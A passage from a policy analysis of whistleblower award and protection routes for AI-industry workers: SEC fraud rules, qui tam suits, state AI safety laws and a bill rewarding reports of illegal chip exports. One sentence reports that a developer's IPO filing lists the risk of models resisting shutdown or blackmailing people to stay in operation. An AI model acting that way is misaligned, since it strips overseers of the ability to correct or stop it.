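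| Price-fixing | Perhaps, from the Justice Department | A criminal fine or similar recovery, and a link to the mail |
| Consumer deception | None from the FTC | May qualify if the company also misled investors |
| Privacy breaches | No general award | Same as for consumer deception |
| Breach of a state AI safety law | None | The state keeps the penalty |
| A danger that breaks no law | None | No penalty to share |

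Illegal exports of AI chips have no award program of their own, although a bill in Congress would create one.

### How a safety claim becomes securities fraud

Securities law forbids a company to mislead people who buy or sell its securities, but it doesn't require the company's products to be safe. Under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main antifraud rule, a company may not misstate a material fact, or leave one out if that makes its other statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The SEC must also show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, though carelessness is enough under some other antifraud provisions.

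A false claim about safety tests can be material because skipped tests can cost investors money. The developer may lose customers, or have to withdraw a model or defend lawsuits. Anthropic warned investors that failing to manage AI safety risks could damage its brand, business and financial condition, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A company that has written this in a prospectus would have trouble arguing later that investors don't care about its safety tests.

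The claim also has to be specific enough to be proved false. Courts usually expect investors to ignore vague praise such as "We take safety seriously." By contrast, someone can check a claim like "Every model goes through a full set of safety tests before release" against the test records.

In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had breached, over what it had told investors about its security. A federal judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, but let the SEC pursue its claim about a page on the company's website that described its password and access controls in some detail. The SEC alleged that employees knew the description was false. The SEC dropped the whole case in November 2025, so even a whistleblower with conclusive evidence about the website would have received no award.

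A company can also mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle an SEC case of this kind. It had warned investors that someone might misuse its users' data, although it had known for about two years that a developer had passed such data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. An insider whose tip led to that case would have been entitled to between $10 million and $30 million.

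Complete silence is usually lawful under Rule 10b-5. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that an omission violates Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes the company's statements misleading. An AI developer that says nothing about its test results therefore faces less risk under the rule than one that describes them selectively.

### Private companies and small penalties

Rule 10b-5 applies to any security, including shares that a startup sells privately to venture capital funds. In April 2025 the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a private company with a shopping app. He had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the SEC, contract workers were completing them by hand. Federal prosecutors charged him with crimes over the same statements to investors.

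A small penalty can be a bigger obstacle to a whistleblower award than the company's private status. In March 2024 the SEC settled its first cases over false AI claims, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions, for a combined $400,000. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that had exaggerated how well its AI took drive-through orders without human help, and imposed no penalty. All three cases fell well short of the $1 million threshold, so no tip about them could have earned an SEC award. A developer that misled investors while raising billions of dollars would probably face a much larger penalty.

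### When an AI developer files to sell shares

A private developer makes promises to a fairly small group of investors, often in confidential documents that a safety engineer never sees. To sell shares to the public, it must file a registration statement with the SEC, and any employee can then compare what it tells investors with what she knows.

Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a November 2 amendment added text on AI safety. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, after it raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had gone public in June. OpenAI filed confidentially that month, but its chief executive,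 Sam Altman, has signaled that it won't go ahead with the listing amid mounting safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's October filing describe risks. One is that its models could advance too fast for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. Another, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, is that models might resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation. Such warnings generally protect a company, because investors cannot easily complain about a risk they were told of. They protect it much less if the company writes that something "could" happen when it already has. An employee who wanted to report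 a misstatement would therefore look for a warning about an event that had already happened when the company issued the warning.

To treat criticism of a prospectus as an allegation of fraud, the SEC would need a particular statement that was false or misleading. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi accuses the company of playing down both the danger and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety. That may be a fair reading, but it is a complaint about emphasis.

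It is also hard to build a case on a promise. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If the company broke that promise in 2028, the breach would not by itself show that he had lied in 2026. An insider would need something like a memo showing that the company had already decided to release its next model on a fixed date, whatever the tests found.

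Going public also lets investors who buy shares in the offering sue over a false registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them, though an insider gets no award from such a suit. The company must then keep filing annual and quarterly reports, each of which can contain new misstatements. Employees gain protection from retaliation under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act when they report securities or shareholder fraud, as two whistleblower lawyers explain in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026).

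A tip can come too early to earn an award. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) describes how SEC staff reviewing a draft registration statement can ask the company to substantiate its claims or expand its discussion of risks. Suppose an employee tells the SEC about a false safety claim during that review, and the company deletes the claim before selling any shares. If the SEC brings no case, she gets no award, even though she has protected investors better than anyone who reports after the sale.

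### Haugen and Zatko

The two best-known whistleblowers from large technology companies both went to the SEC, and there is no public record of an award to either.

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, arguing that the company had misled investors by publicly describing its services as safer than its own research showed, for example on the mental health of teenage girls. She also gave the documents to *The Wall Street Journal* and testified before the Senate. The SEC has not announced a case against the company based on her complaints. Dozens of states sued it in 2023 over harm to young users, but a state's civil suit doesn't count toward an SEC award.

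Twitter fired Peiter Zatko, its head of security, in January 2022. That July he complained to the SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department, alleging that Twitter had serious security weaknesses, had misled the public about fake accounts, and had broken a 2011 agreement with the FTC to protect users' data. The SEC could have paid him a share of any large penalty for misleading investors, but it has announced no case over his allegations. The FTC could not have paid him for reporting the alleged breach of the 2011 agreement, arguably the most direct violation he described. Before he complained, Twitter had reportedly agreed to pay him about $7 million over lost compensation.

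The SEC removes names and identifying details from its award orders, so it may have paid other technology workers without the public knowing. But an award follows an enforcement case, which is normally public.

### Agreements that keep people from the SEC

An employee who doesn't report for fear of breaking a contract cannot earn an award. SEC Rule 21F-17 therefore forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. To prove a breach of the rule, the SEC doesn't have to show that the company enforced the agreement or that it stopped a particular person from reporting.

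The SEC also applies the rule to agreements that let employees report but make them give up any award. It reasons that such a waiver removes the incentive Congress created. In September 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy technology company, $225,000 for including such waivers in separation agreements. A year later it fined seven listed companies more than $3 million in total for similar terms.

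In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, they alleged that the company had used non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC, required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them waive whistleblower compensation. The firm represented OpenAI whistleblowers, so it is not a neutral source, but the alleged terms closely resemble those for which the SEC had fined other companies. Being a private company would not have been a defense for OpenAI, just as it was not for Monolith.

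Although OpenAI has since changed its agreements, the SEC has not announced any action against it, so the complaint seems to have produced no penalty and no award. Even a successful case might have earned the whistleblowers nothing, because many penalties under Rule 21F-17 are below $1 million. (Some are far above it. JPMorgan's securities business paid $18 million in January 2024 over agreements with its clients.)

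Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organization, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information but has not disclosed what it was. If the accusation is accurate, the rule would not have covered that disclosure, and telling a nonprofit doesn't earn an award. Sending the same facts to the SEC might have earned one, but only if they showed a violation of securities law.

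Similarly, federal trade secret law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer only when they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, as the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out. An employee who discloses a trade secret to report a danger that breaks no law does not have that immunity.

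### False claims to federal customers

Under the False Claims Act, a company that cheats the federal government when selling to it can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. An insider who sues on the government's behalf, in what is called a qui tam suit, usually gets 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government takes over the suit and 25 to 30 percent if it does not.

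Technology workers have most visibly been paid for reporting security problems through this route. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million to settle a suit by its former head of cybersecurity, Brian Markus, who had accused it of misrepresenting how well it met the security requirements in its federal contracts. Markus received $2.61 million. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems whose software had security weaknesses. The former director who had brought the suit received $1.9 million. The government argued that Illumina's claims could be false whether or not anyone had broken into the systems.

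That reasoning could extend to AI. Suppose a developer sells a model to a federal agency under a contract that requires it to run certain safety tests, and it certifies tests it never ran. If the government lost $5 million, the developer could owe $15 million before penalties. An employee who pursued the case alone could receive between $3.75 million and $4.5 million. She would have to prove that the false certification was material to the government's decision to pay, which would be difficult if the agency knew about the skipped tests and kept buying the model.

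The government can also end a suit that it has declined to join. Brook Jackson, who worked for a contractor that ran some of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, sued under the False Claims Act over the trials' scientific integrity. The government first left her to pursue the case but later asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that her claims lacked merit and conflicted with public health policy. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on November 13, 2026, in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026). The government might also seek to dismiss an AI tester's suit over a model that the Defense Department was eager to use.

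### The constitutional challenge

Some defendants argue that qui tam suits are unconstitutional, and in September 2024 a federal judge in Florida agreed. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, had accused a group of medical companies of misrepresenting patients' conditions to Medicare. The government declined to join her suit, and she pursued it for five years. The judge ruled that she was exercising so much government power that she counted as an officer of the United States, and that nobody had properly appointed her.

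A unanimous panel of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, vacated that ruling on September 1, 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026). The court found that a relator does not hold a continuing position, as an officer does, because her role lasts for one case and she receives a single payment that depends on winning it. National Law Review's *Qui Tam Survives* (2026) explains the court's reasons in more detail. In November the court sent another suit back to a lower court based on this decision, according to Minsky's *11th Circ. Revives Fla. Small Biz Qui Tam After Key Ruling* (2026).

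The Eleventh Circuit left the trial judge to decide whether qui tam suits give private people executive power that belongs to the president, and whether they prevent him from taking care that the laws are faithfully executed. Holland & Knight (2026) calculates that the defendants had until November 30 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. A similar challenge is pending in the Third Circuit over the largest judgment ever won in a qui tam case that the government did not join, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality*.

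Three Supreme Court justices have expressed doubts about whether qui tam suits are constitutional. According to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*, Justices Kavanaugh and Thomas wrote in 2025 that the suits "raise substantial constitutional questions." Justice Barrett joined a similar opinion in 2023. Since three justices are not a majority and qui tam suits date back to the country's founding, the suits are more likely than not to survive. If they don't, SEC and IRS awards should be safe from the same argument because a government agency decides whether to bring those cases.

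### Taxes, sanctions, vehicles and prices

Technology workers can seek IRS awards for reporting tax fraud on the same terms as anyone else. If an AI developer claimed research tax credits for work it never did, an employee who reported it could seek a mandatory award in a large case or a discretionary award in a small one.

A worker who reports sanctions evasion, such as a cloud company knowingly selling computing power to a blocked Iranian bank, is still waiting for FinCEN's rule. FinCEN's award covers violations of sanctions, which mostly restrict dealings with particular people, companies and countries. Export controls restrict where particular goods and technologies may go, so a report of advanced chips shipped to China without a license would not normally qualify unless the deal also involved money laundering or a sanctioned buyer.

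NHTSA's award comes closest to rewarding reports of physical danger. It covers serious defects, including faults in driving software. An engineer at a company that supplies such software to a carmaker could probably claim as an employee of a parts supplier. But NHTSA can pay awards only out of sanctions, which a company typically owes because it hid a defect or recalled vehicles too late. If the engineer's report led to a prompt recall, there might be no sanctions from which to pay an award.

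Awards for reporting price-fixing by software have a similar gap. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that its rent-setting software let competing landlords share data and align their prices. The case was civil, and RealPage's November 2025 settlement with the department included no fine, so an insider who had exposed the software would have earned nothing from the antitrust award program.

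Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee* lists the CFTC's program with the SEC's among the options for AI workers. The CFTC's program could cover reports about a firm that sells customers a fake AI system for trading futures, but not most of what AI developers do.

### Consumers and privacy

A whistleblower's eligibility for an award can depend on which agency collects the penalty. In the Facebook data scandal, the company paid the SEC $100 million for misleading investors, and in the same month agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking its privacy commitments to the FTC. The larger penalty carried no award, because the FTC has no authority to pay one. An insider who knows about a privacy breach therefore has a financial reason to look for false statements her employer made to investors about privacy. A small private company may have told investors nothing on the subject,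 so she may find none.

One proposal would let California's privacy agency pay people who report violations of the state's privacy law. The awards might be modest. In 2025 the agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, and an award on the SEC's scale of 10 to 30 percent would have been between $135,000 and $405,000.

States already pay for some kinds of information. Many have their own false claims acts, which reward people who expose fraud on state agencies. New York's also covers large tax frauds. In 2018, a whistleblower received more than $60 million from the state's $330 million settlement with the phone company Sprint over unpaid sales tax. Indiana and Utah can pay for tips about securities fraud. If a developer made false safety claims to sell an AI system to a state government, one of these laws might cover a report about it.

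### State AI safety laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also bars developers from making materially false statements about those risks. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties from large developers that break the law, but the person who reported them gets no share of the money.

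California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger that results from a catastrophic risk, which is roughly a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government call this threshold prohibitively high and object that SB 53, unlike other California laws, doesn't expressly let whistleblowers recover compensation for economic harm or emotional distress. An older California statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects workers more broadly, but only when they report a violation of law. Illinois protects any employee who in good faith reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, according to the Institute for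 Law & AI.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report security and safety incidents. On September 17, 2026, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers to report dangerous or possibly illegal conduct in AI development (Gurrieri, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*, 2026). They can report anonymously through an online portal (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). Until the act takes effect, James can rely on New York's data security law, the federal law against computer hacking and her general civil powers, according to Mondaq. In November she created a unit to enforce the state's AI safety laws (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026).

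James has given these workers a place to send information but has not offered to pay for it. An employee who also wants an award can seek one by sending the same facts to the SEC if they involve investors. It is safer to do this early, because if the attorney general's staff question her first, her later report to the SEC may no longer count as voluntary.

### The tester's chances

The tester has a credible claim to an award for reporting fact (A), the false statement to investors about safety tests. She can check the statement against the test records, and she can qualify even if the company is private. The exclusion for compliance staff should not apply to her.

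The main weakness in her claim to an award is the likely size of the penalty. The SEC's cases over AI claims have mostly been small, and it has been bringing fewer cases of every kind. Her chances are much better if the company used the false statement to raise billions of dollars than if it raised $20 million. If the company made the same promise in a federal contract, she might also be able to bring a qui tam suit. The statement may also violate SB 53. If her employer is in California, she could therefore report it to the state attorney general with legal protection, but she wouldn't receive an award for that report.

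She would not earn an award for reporting fact (C), the test showing that the model can carry out attacks on critical infrastructure. The company has said nothing false about the result, so there is no fraud on investors or customers to penalize.

Her protection is also uncertain. In Bullock and Arnold's version of the case, the attacks would cripple infrastructure but cause only tens of millions of dollars in damage. That is well short of SB 53's threshold, unless the attacks could also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Section 1102.5 would not protect her either, because the company has broken no law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably cover her if the company had failed to respond properly to the danger. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but the bill was still pending in November, according to The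 Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Fact (C) could earn an award, even with no change to the model, if the company filed to sell shares to the public. The filing would have to describe the company's material risks. If it said the models "could" one day help attackers but omitted that the company's own test had already shown this, the tester could report the company to the SEC for misleading investors, and the SEC could penalize it.

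## The bill to reward reports of illegal chip exports

The reseller described in fact (B) broke the export rules, so BIS can fine it, but no law lets BIS share the fine with the tester. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would allow this. It is the clearest case so far of lawmakers trying to fill a gap in award authority in the AI field. The Senate passed its version, S. 1473, on May 20, 2026. The House has its own version, H.R. 6322, but neither was law as of December 5, 2026.

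### How restricted chips reach China

The United States requires a license to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule also covers many chips made abroad with American technology, including those from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, therefore couldn't order AI chips directly from TSMC, so it got them through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that placed the orders. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, calls Sophgo a front company. In a letter quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, he says Huawei obtained millions of chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) this way in 2023 and 2024. The scheme came to light in October 2024, after a Canadian research firm took apart a Huawei processor and found a TSMC chip inside. A Sophgo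 employee who knew the real customer could have revealed it much earlier.

Other networks smuggle finished chips. At least eight Chinese networks have each handled deals worth more than $100 million, according to press reports cited in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and that the government had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. Prosecutors said that people in US warehouses had replaced the Nvidia labels with labels from an invented brand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer, helped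 provide restricted chips to China. *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), a coalition letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation, cites reports that a Chinese developer trained its Kimi K3 model on restricted Nvidia chips, at least partly in China.

These schemes are hard to detect from outside because the paperwork names a buyer and a country that export rules allow. But they need warehouse workers, freight agents, bookkeepers and engineers, some of whom know where the chips are going.

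### What BIS can offer now

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fine an exporter up to twice the value of an illegal sale or a fixed sum per violation, whichever is greater. It accepts tips, but for awards it refers informants to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), whose program covers money laundering and sanctions and has not yet paid anyone. FinCEN can pay an award only if the Treasury or the Justice Department brings a successful case, so a tip that leads only to a BIS penalty doesn't qualify. If there is such a case, a BIS penalty based on the same information can probably count as a related action and increase the award.

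This gap matters because BIS often acts alone. In April 2023 it fined Seagate $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei without a license, then the largest penalty it had imposed on its own. An insider who had exposed those sales could not have claimed an award from FinCEN. Under the bill's formula, BIS could have paid that person between $30 million and $90 million.

*Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*, a law firm's article in the National Law Review, lists a qui tam suit under the False Claims Act and the Justice Department's pilot program as other routes. Neither fits an ordinary smuggling case very well. An unlicensed export usually costs the government no money, so a qui tam suit would have nothing to recover unless the exporter also cheated on customs duties or a federal contract. The pilot can pay only from forfeited property, and only at the department's discretion.

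In July 2025, the Senate Appropriations Committee also endorsed a proposal to urge BIS to create a reward program for reports of illegal chip exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025). But a committee's urging does not give BIS award authority, so the agency could at most have offered modest fixed rewards from its own budget.

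### What the Senate passed

The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, as passed by the Senate, would add a section to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Anyone could claim an award, including non-US citizens, which matters when most witnesses live in Asia. The exceptions are federal employees doing their jobs and people on the Treasury's main sanctions list or either of two Commerce Department lists, one of people denied export privileges and one of foreign parties that need special licenses.

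A claimant would have to volunteer original information, defined much as the SEC defines it, and submit it under penalty of perjury. If the information led to a fine for an export violation, BIS could pay the claimant 10 to 30 percent of what it collected. The bill sets no minimum fine, so even a $200,000 fine could produce an award of $20,000 to $60,000. In setting the percentage, BIS would consider how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was.

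But BIS would not have to pay an award. Under the Senate bill, the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes BIS, "may pay" one, so the 10 percent minimum applies only if the Secretary decides to pay something. The percentages, the fund and much of the wording follow the SEC's program, which Warner's office describes as the model, but on the duty to pay, the bill is closer to NHTSA's program. The bill also gives claimants no right to appeal.

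BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a tip was credible, and would have to open a formal investigation if it was. It would have to update the whistleblower within 90 days of her report and at least every 90 days after that, but could leave out anything that might compromise an investigation, including the fact that one exists. The updates might therefore tell her almost nothing, though that would still be better than hearing nothing for years, as SEC whistleblowers can.

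**Compliance staff.** The bill largely copies the SEC's exclusion of compliance and internal audit staff from awards, along with its exceptions for preventing financial harm, for obstruction and for people who have waited 120 days after reporting internally. The financial exception suits securities law better than export controls, because the main harm from a smuggled chip is to national security. An export compliance officer who learns that servers will leave for a Chinese military laboratory on Friday may not qualify for any exception before they ship. She could still report at once, but she would risk losing the award. The Justice Department's pilot has an exception for crimes likely to harm national security, which would suit this bill better.

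A whistleblower whose employer retaliated against her would have the same remedies and the same time to sue as an SEC whistleblower. The protection covers reports to an employer, but the bill defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the Secretary. The Supreme Court read a similar definition in the Dodd-Frank Act to exclude people who had reported only inside their company, and courts might read this one the same way.

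The Senate added forfeited property to the program's stated purpose but not to the clause on awards, which still mentions only fines. If a tip lets agents seize $20 million of chips at the port and BIS never collects a fine, the informant gets nothing, even though stopping the chips before they leave the country is the ideal result for security.

### The three versions

Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Senate's original *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) in April. Representatives Tom Kean and Julie Johnson introduced the House's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) in November. All three texts set the award at 10 to 30 percent of the fine collected.

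| | Senate, as introduced | Senate, as passed | House, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must BIS pay? | No | No | Yes |
| Minimum fine | None | None | Over $1 million |
| Updates to the whistleblower | Every 30 days | Every 90 days | After 60 days, then every 180 |
| Limit on investigations | 180 days, unless particularly complex | A reasonable time | A reasonable time |
| Blacklists that bar a claim | Treasury's only | Treasury's and two of Commerce's | Treasury's and two of Commerce's |
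| Perjury declaration for an award | No | Yes | No |
| Kept in the fund at year's end | Nothing | Estimated outstanding awards | $100 million, or pending awards if larger |
| Ban on impeding reports to Commerce | No | No | Yes |

Most of the Senate's changes made the program easier for BIS to run. The change to the fund also helps whistleblowers, because under the original wording the money for a pending award could have gone to the Treasury before BIS decided the claim. The press release from Warner's office still lists updates every 30 days, which is out of date.

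The House version is better for a whistleblower whose report leads to a fine above $1 million. BIS would have to pay her, and her employer could not use a confidentiality agreement to stop her from going to the Commerce Department. She would also be protected from retaliation if she had told only her employer. For smaller fines, the Senate version is better because the House version would not authorize an award.

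### Still not law

The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent, meaning no senator objected. According to the Congressional Record (2026), the Senate took the bill from the Banking Committee, replaced its text with Rounds's amended version and passed it without a recorded vote. Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists one further action the next day and the House as the next step. On June 11, whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) described the bill as pending in the House.

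The annual defense bill was a quicker route because Congress passes one every year. In June, Kean offered the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would have added a slightly revised House version of the whistleblower bill to the defense bill. His revision gave BIS 180 days instead of 120 to set up the program and let it consider any other factor it found relevant to an award.

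Other chip bills have advanced further. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's defense bill already contained three of them. The AI Overwatch Act would tighten control of chip sales, the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. In early December, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include all three in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The whistleblower bill is not one of the three. Congress had not yet released the final text, so the bill could still be added, but nothing suggests it will be.

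The bill has no strong opponents, but its natural supporters have asked for other things first. FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026) describes a letter from more than 20 national security experts and advocates that requested five export measures. The letter from the Foundation for American Innovation and its allies requested three, and neither letter's list included whistleblower awards.

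The House can still pass S. 1473 as a standalone bill until this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. After that, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Its prospects in the next Congress look reasonable, since no senator objected to it and Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, strongly supports the chip restrictions in the Senate's defense bill.

If the other bills became law alongside an award program, their new restrictions would create new violations to report. But BIS could learn from tracking that a shipment was missing before any insider reported it, and an informant cannot earn an award for what BIS already knows. The informant would need to add something the tracking doesn't show, such as who arranged the diversion.

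### From $100 million to $1 billion

Suppose a freight company's bookkeeper reports that a server maker is shipping restricted chips to China through Malaysia, and BIS fines the server maker $100 million. If BIS collects all of it and decides to pay her, she gets between $10 million and $30 million. If the server maker can pay only $40 million, the range falls to between $4 million and $12 million. She may also have to wait, because BIS sometimes lets a company pay over time, as it did when its settlement with Seagate allowed five years.

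In April 2025, press reports said TSMC could be fined $1 billion or more over the Huawei chips. Under the bill, BIS could pay an informant up to 30 percent of a $1 billion fine, or $300 million, which would exceed the SEC's record award. It could also pay $100 million or nothing. A new informant could not earn an award just by revealing the diversion, because the government has known about it since 2024. An insider at Sophgo might have been offered up to $300 million in 2023, if the law had existed and BIS had gone on to fine TSMC $1 billion.

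Such fines are rare. BIS's penalties total about $29 million in a median year, so a single $1 billion fine would equal more than 34 median years of penalties. If whistleblowers had contributed to half of the penalties in a median year, that year's awards would total between $1.45 million and $4.35 million.

Awards would come from a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund. BIS would deposit into the fund every fine from a case that began because of a whistleblower's information or depended on it. BIS could spend the money on awards and on running the program. Once it had paid all outstanding awards, it could also spend the money on enforcing export controls generally. Any money left at the end of the year would go to the Treasury, except the estimated amount needed for awards still to be paid.

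Uneven income is a greater danger to the program's staff funding than to its awards. Each successful case would normally bring in its own money, and the award could never be more than 30 percent of it. The fund also has no ceiling like the one that left the CFTC short of money. After a $1 billion fine, the staff would have more than they could spend, but the Senate version would take away almost all the surplus at the end of the year, so they might start the next one with very little. The House version would let the fund keep $100 million, which could cover several years of low income.

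It is less clear whether criminal fines would go into the new fund. One clause of the Senate version bars the new fund from receiving money due to the Crime Victims Fund, which gets most federal criminal fines, while another bars the Crime Victims Fund from receiving fines due to the new fund. Neither clause establishes which fund the fines are due to. The drafters should resolve this before the bill becomes law, because many of the worst smuggling cases are criminal cases.

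### Smugglers who cannot pay

An award based on the money the government collects works best when the violator is a large company with assets in the United States. Many smugglers are small foreign resellers or shell companies. BIS could fine such a firm $50 million and collect nothing. It could also cut the firm off from American technology, which might do more for national security than the fine, but the whistleblower would get no award for this.

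Smuggling networks buy their chips from suppliers. BIS can impose civil penalties on an exporter that didn't know it was breaking the rules, so a tip about a shell company may lead to a fine on the American supplier that failed to check its customer. But the supplier may have been careful, or BIS may be lenient with a company that another firm deceived. A fixed reward for information that stops a shipment would cover these cases better. The bill doesn't include one, though the Attorney General could use the office's general power to pay rewards alongside it.

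### An agency that profits from penalties

BIS would gain from large penalties. If it collected $100 million and paid a $30 million award, it would have up to $70 million left for the program and for enforcement that year. Its total budget in fiscal 2025 was about $191 million. The prospect of this money might lead BIS to press weak cases or demand larger settlements than the violations deserve. A company that depends on BIS for export licenses may also be reluctant to fight.

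The risk is limited because BIS would keep money only from whistleblower cases and would lose whatever it did not spend by the end of the year. The law also caps each penalty. Under-enforcement seems the more pressing problem now. The *Issue Brief* from IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, calls BIS's ability to enforce its controls "seriously lacking." If Congress were still worried, it could let the fund pay for awards and the program's running costs but not for general enforcement.

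That change would also remove a conflict of interest that may matter more to whistleblowers. Under the Senate version, BIS decides whether to pay an award, and it can spend the fund's money on enforcement once no awards are outstanding. If it refused to pay the bookkeeper, it would have up to $30 million more for enforcement. The House version weakens that incentive because BIS would owe her at least $10 million, though it could still save $20 million by choosing the lowest percentage. None of the chip bills copies the rule that bars the SEC from considering its fund's balance when it sets an award.

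### Tips without investigators

More tips would help only if BIS had people to follow them up. The Justice Department's pilot received more than 1,000 submissions in about its first 16 months. If BIS received 1,000 a year and took the full 60 days allowed for each initial review, it would have about 160 under review at any time. It would also have to open a formal investigation of every credible tip. The sponsors dropped the 180-day limit on investigations, which suggests they saw the problem. Without more staff, BIS might meet the 60-day deadline by reading tips quickly and rejecting the difficult ones.

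An insider who supplies the invoices and the real customer's name may spare investigators months of tracing shell companies. BIS could ban people who repeatedly send reports that aren't credible, and the perjury rule should discourage some invented claims. These measures would reduce the number of bad tips, but BIS would still have to read every tip to find the useful ones.

The shortage would be worst at the beginning because the bill appropriates no new money, which Warner's office presents as a merit. Until the first fine from a whistleblower's tip arrived, BIS would have to pay for the portal, publicity and staff from its existing budget. An export case can easily take two or three years, so if the program cost $5 million a year, BIS might have to take $10 million to $15 million from other work before the fund received anything.

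IAPS argues that the program is likely to pay for itself, citing the SEC's program, which has helped to generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade. That comparison is generous, since the SEC would have won some of that money without whistleblowers and can collect from its targets more easily. But the BIS program could break even with far less. If it cost $5 million a year and paid every award at 30 percent, it would need about $7.1 million a year in additional fines, roughly a quarter of BIS's fines in a median year. So IAPS is probably right that the program would pay for itself in the long run. An appropriation of a few million dollars would cover the first years, and BIS could repay it from the fund.

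Unlike FinCEN, BIS would not have to wait for rules before paying awards. The Senate version of the bill gives BIS 120 days to set up the program and does not make awards depend on regulations.

### The tester and the reseller

If BIS fined the reseller described in fact (B) $20 million today, the tester would get no share of the fine. FinCEN could pay her only if the sale also involved money laundering or a sanctioned buyer.

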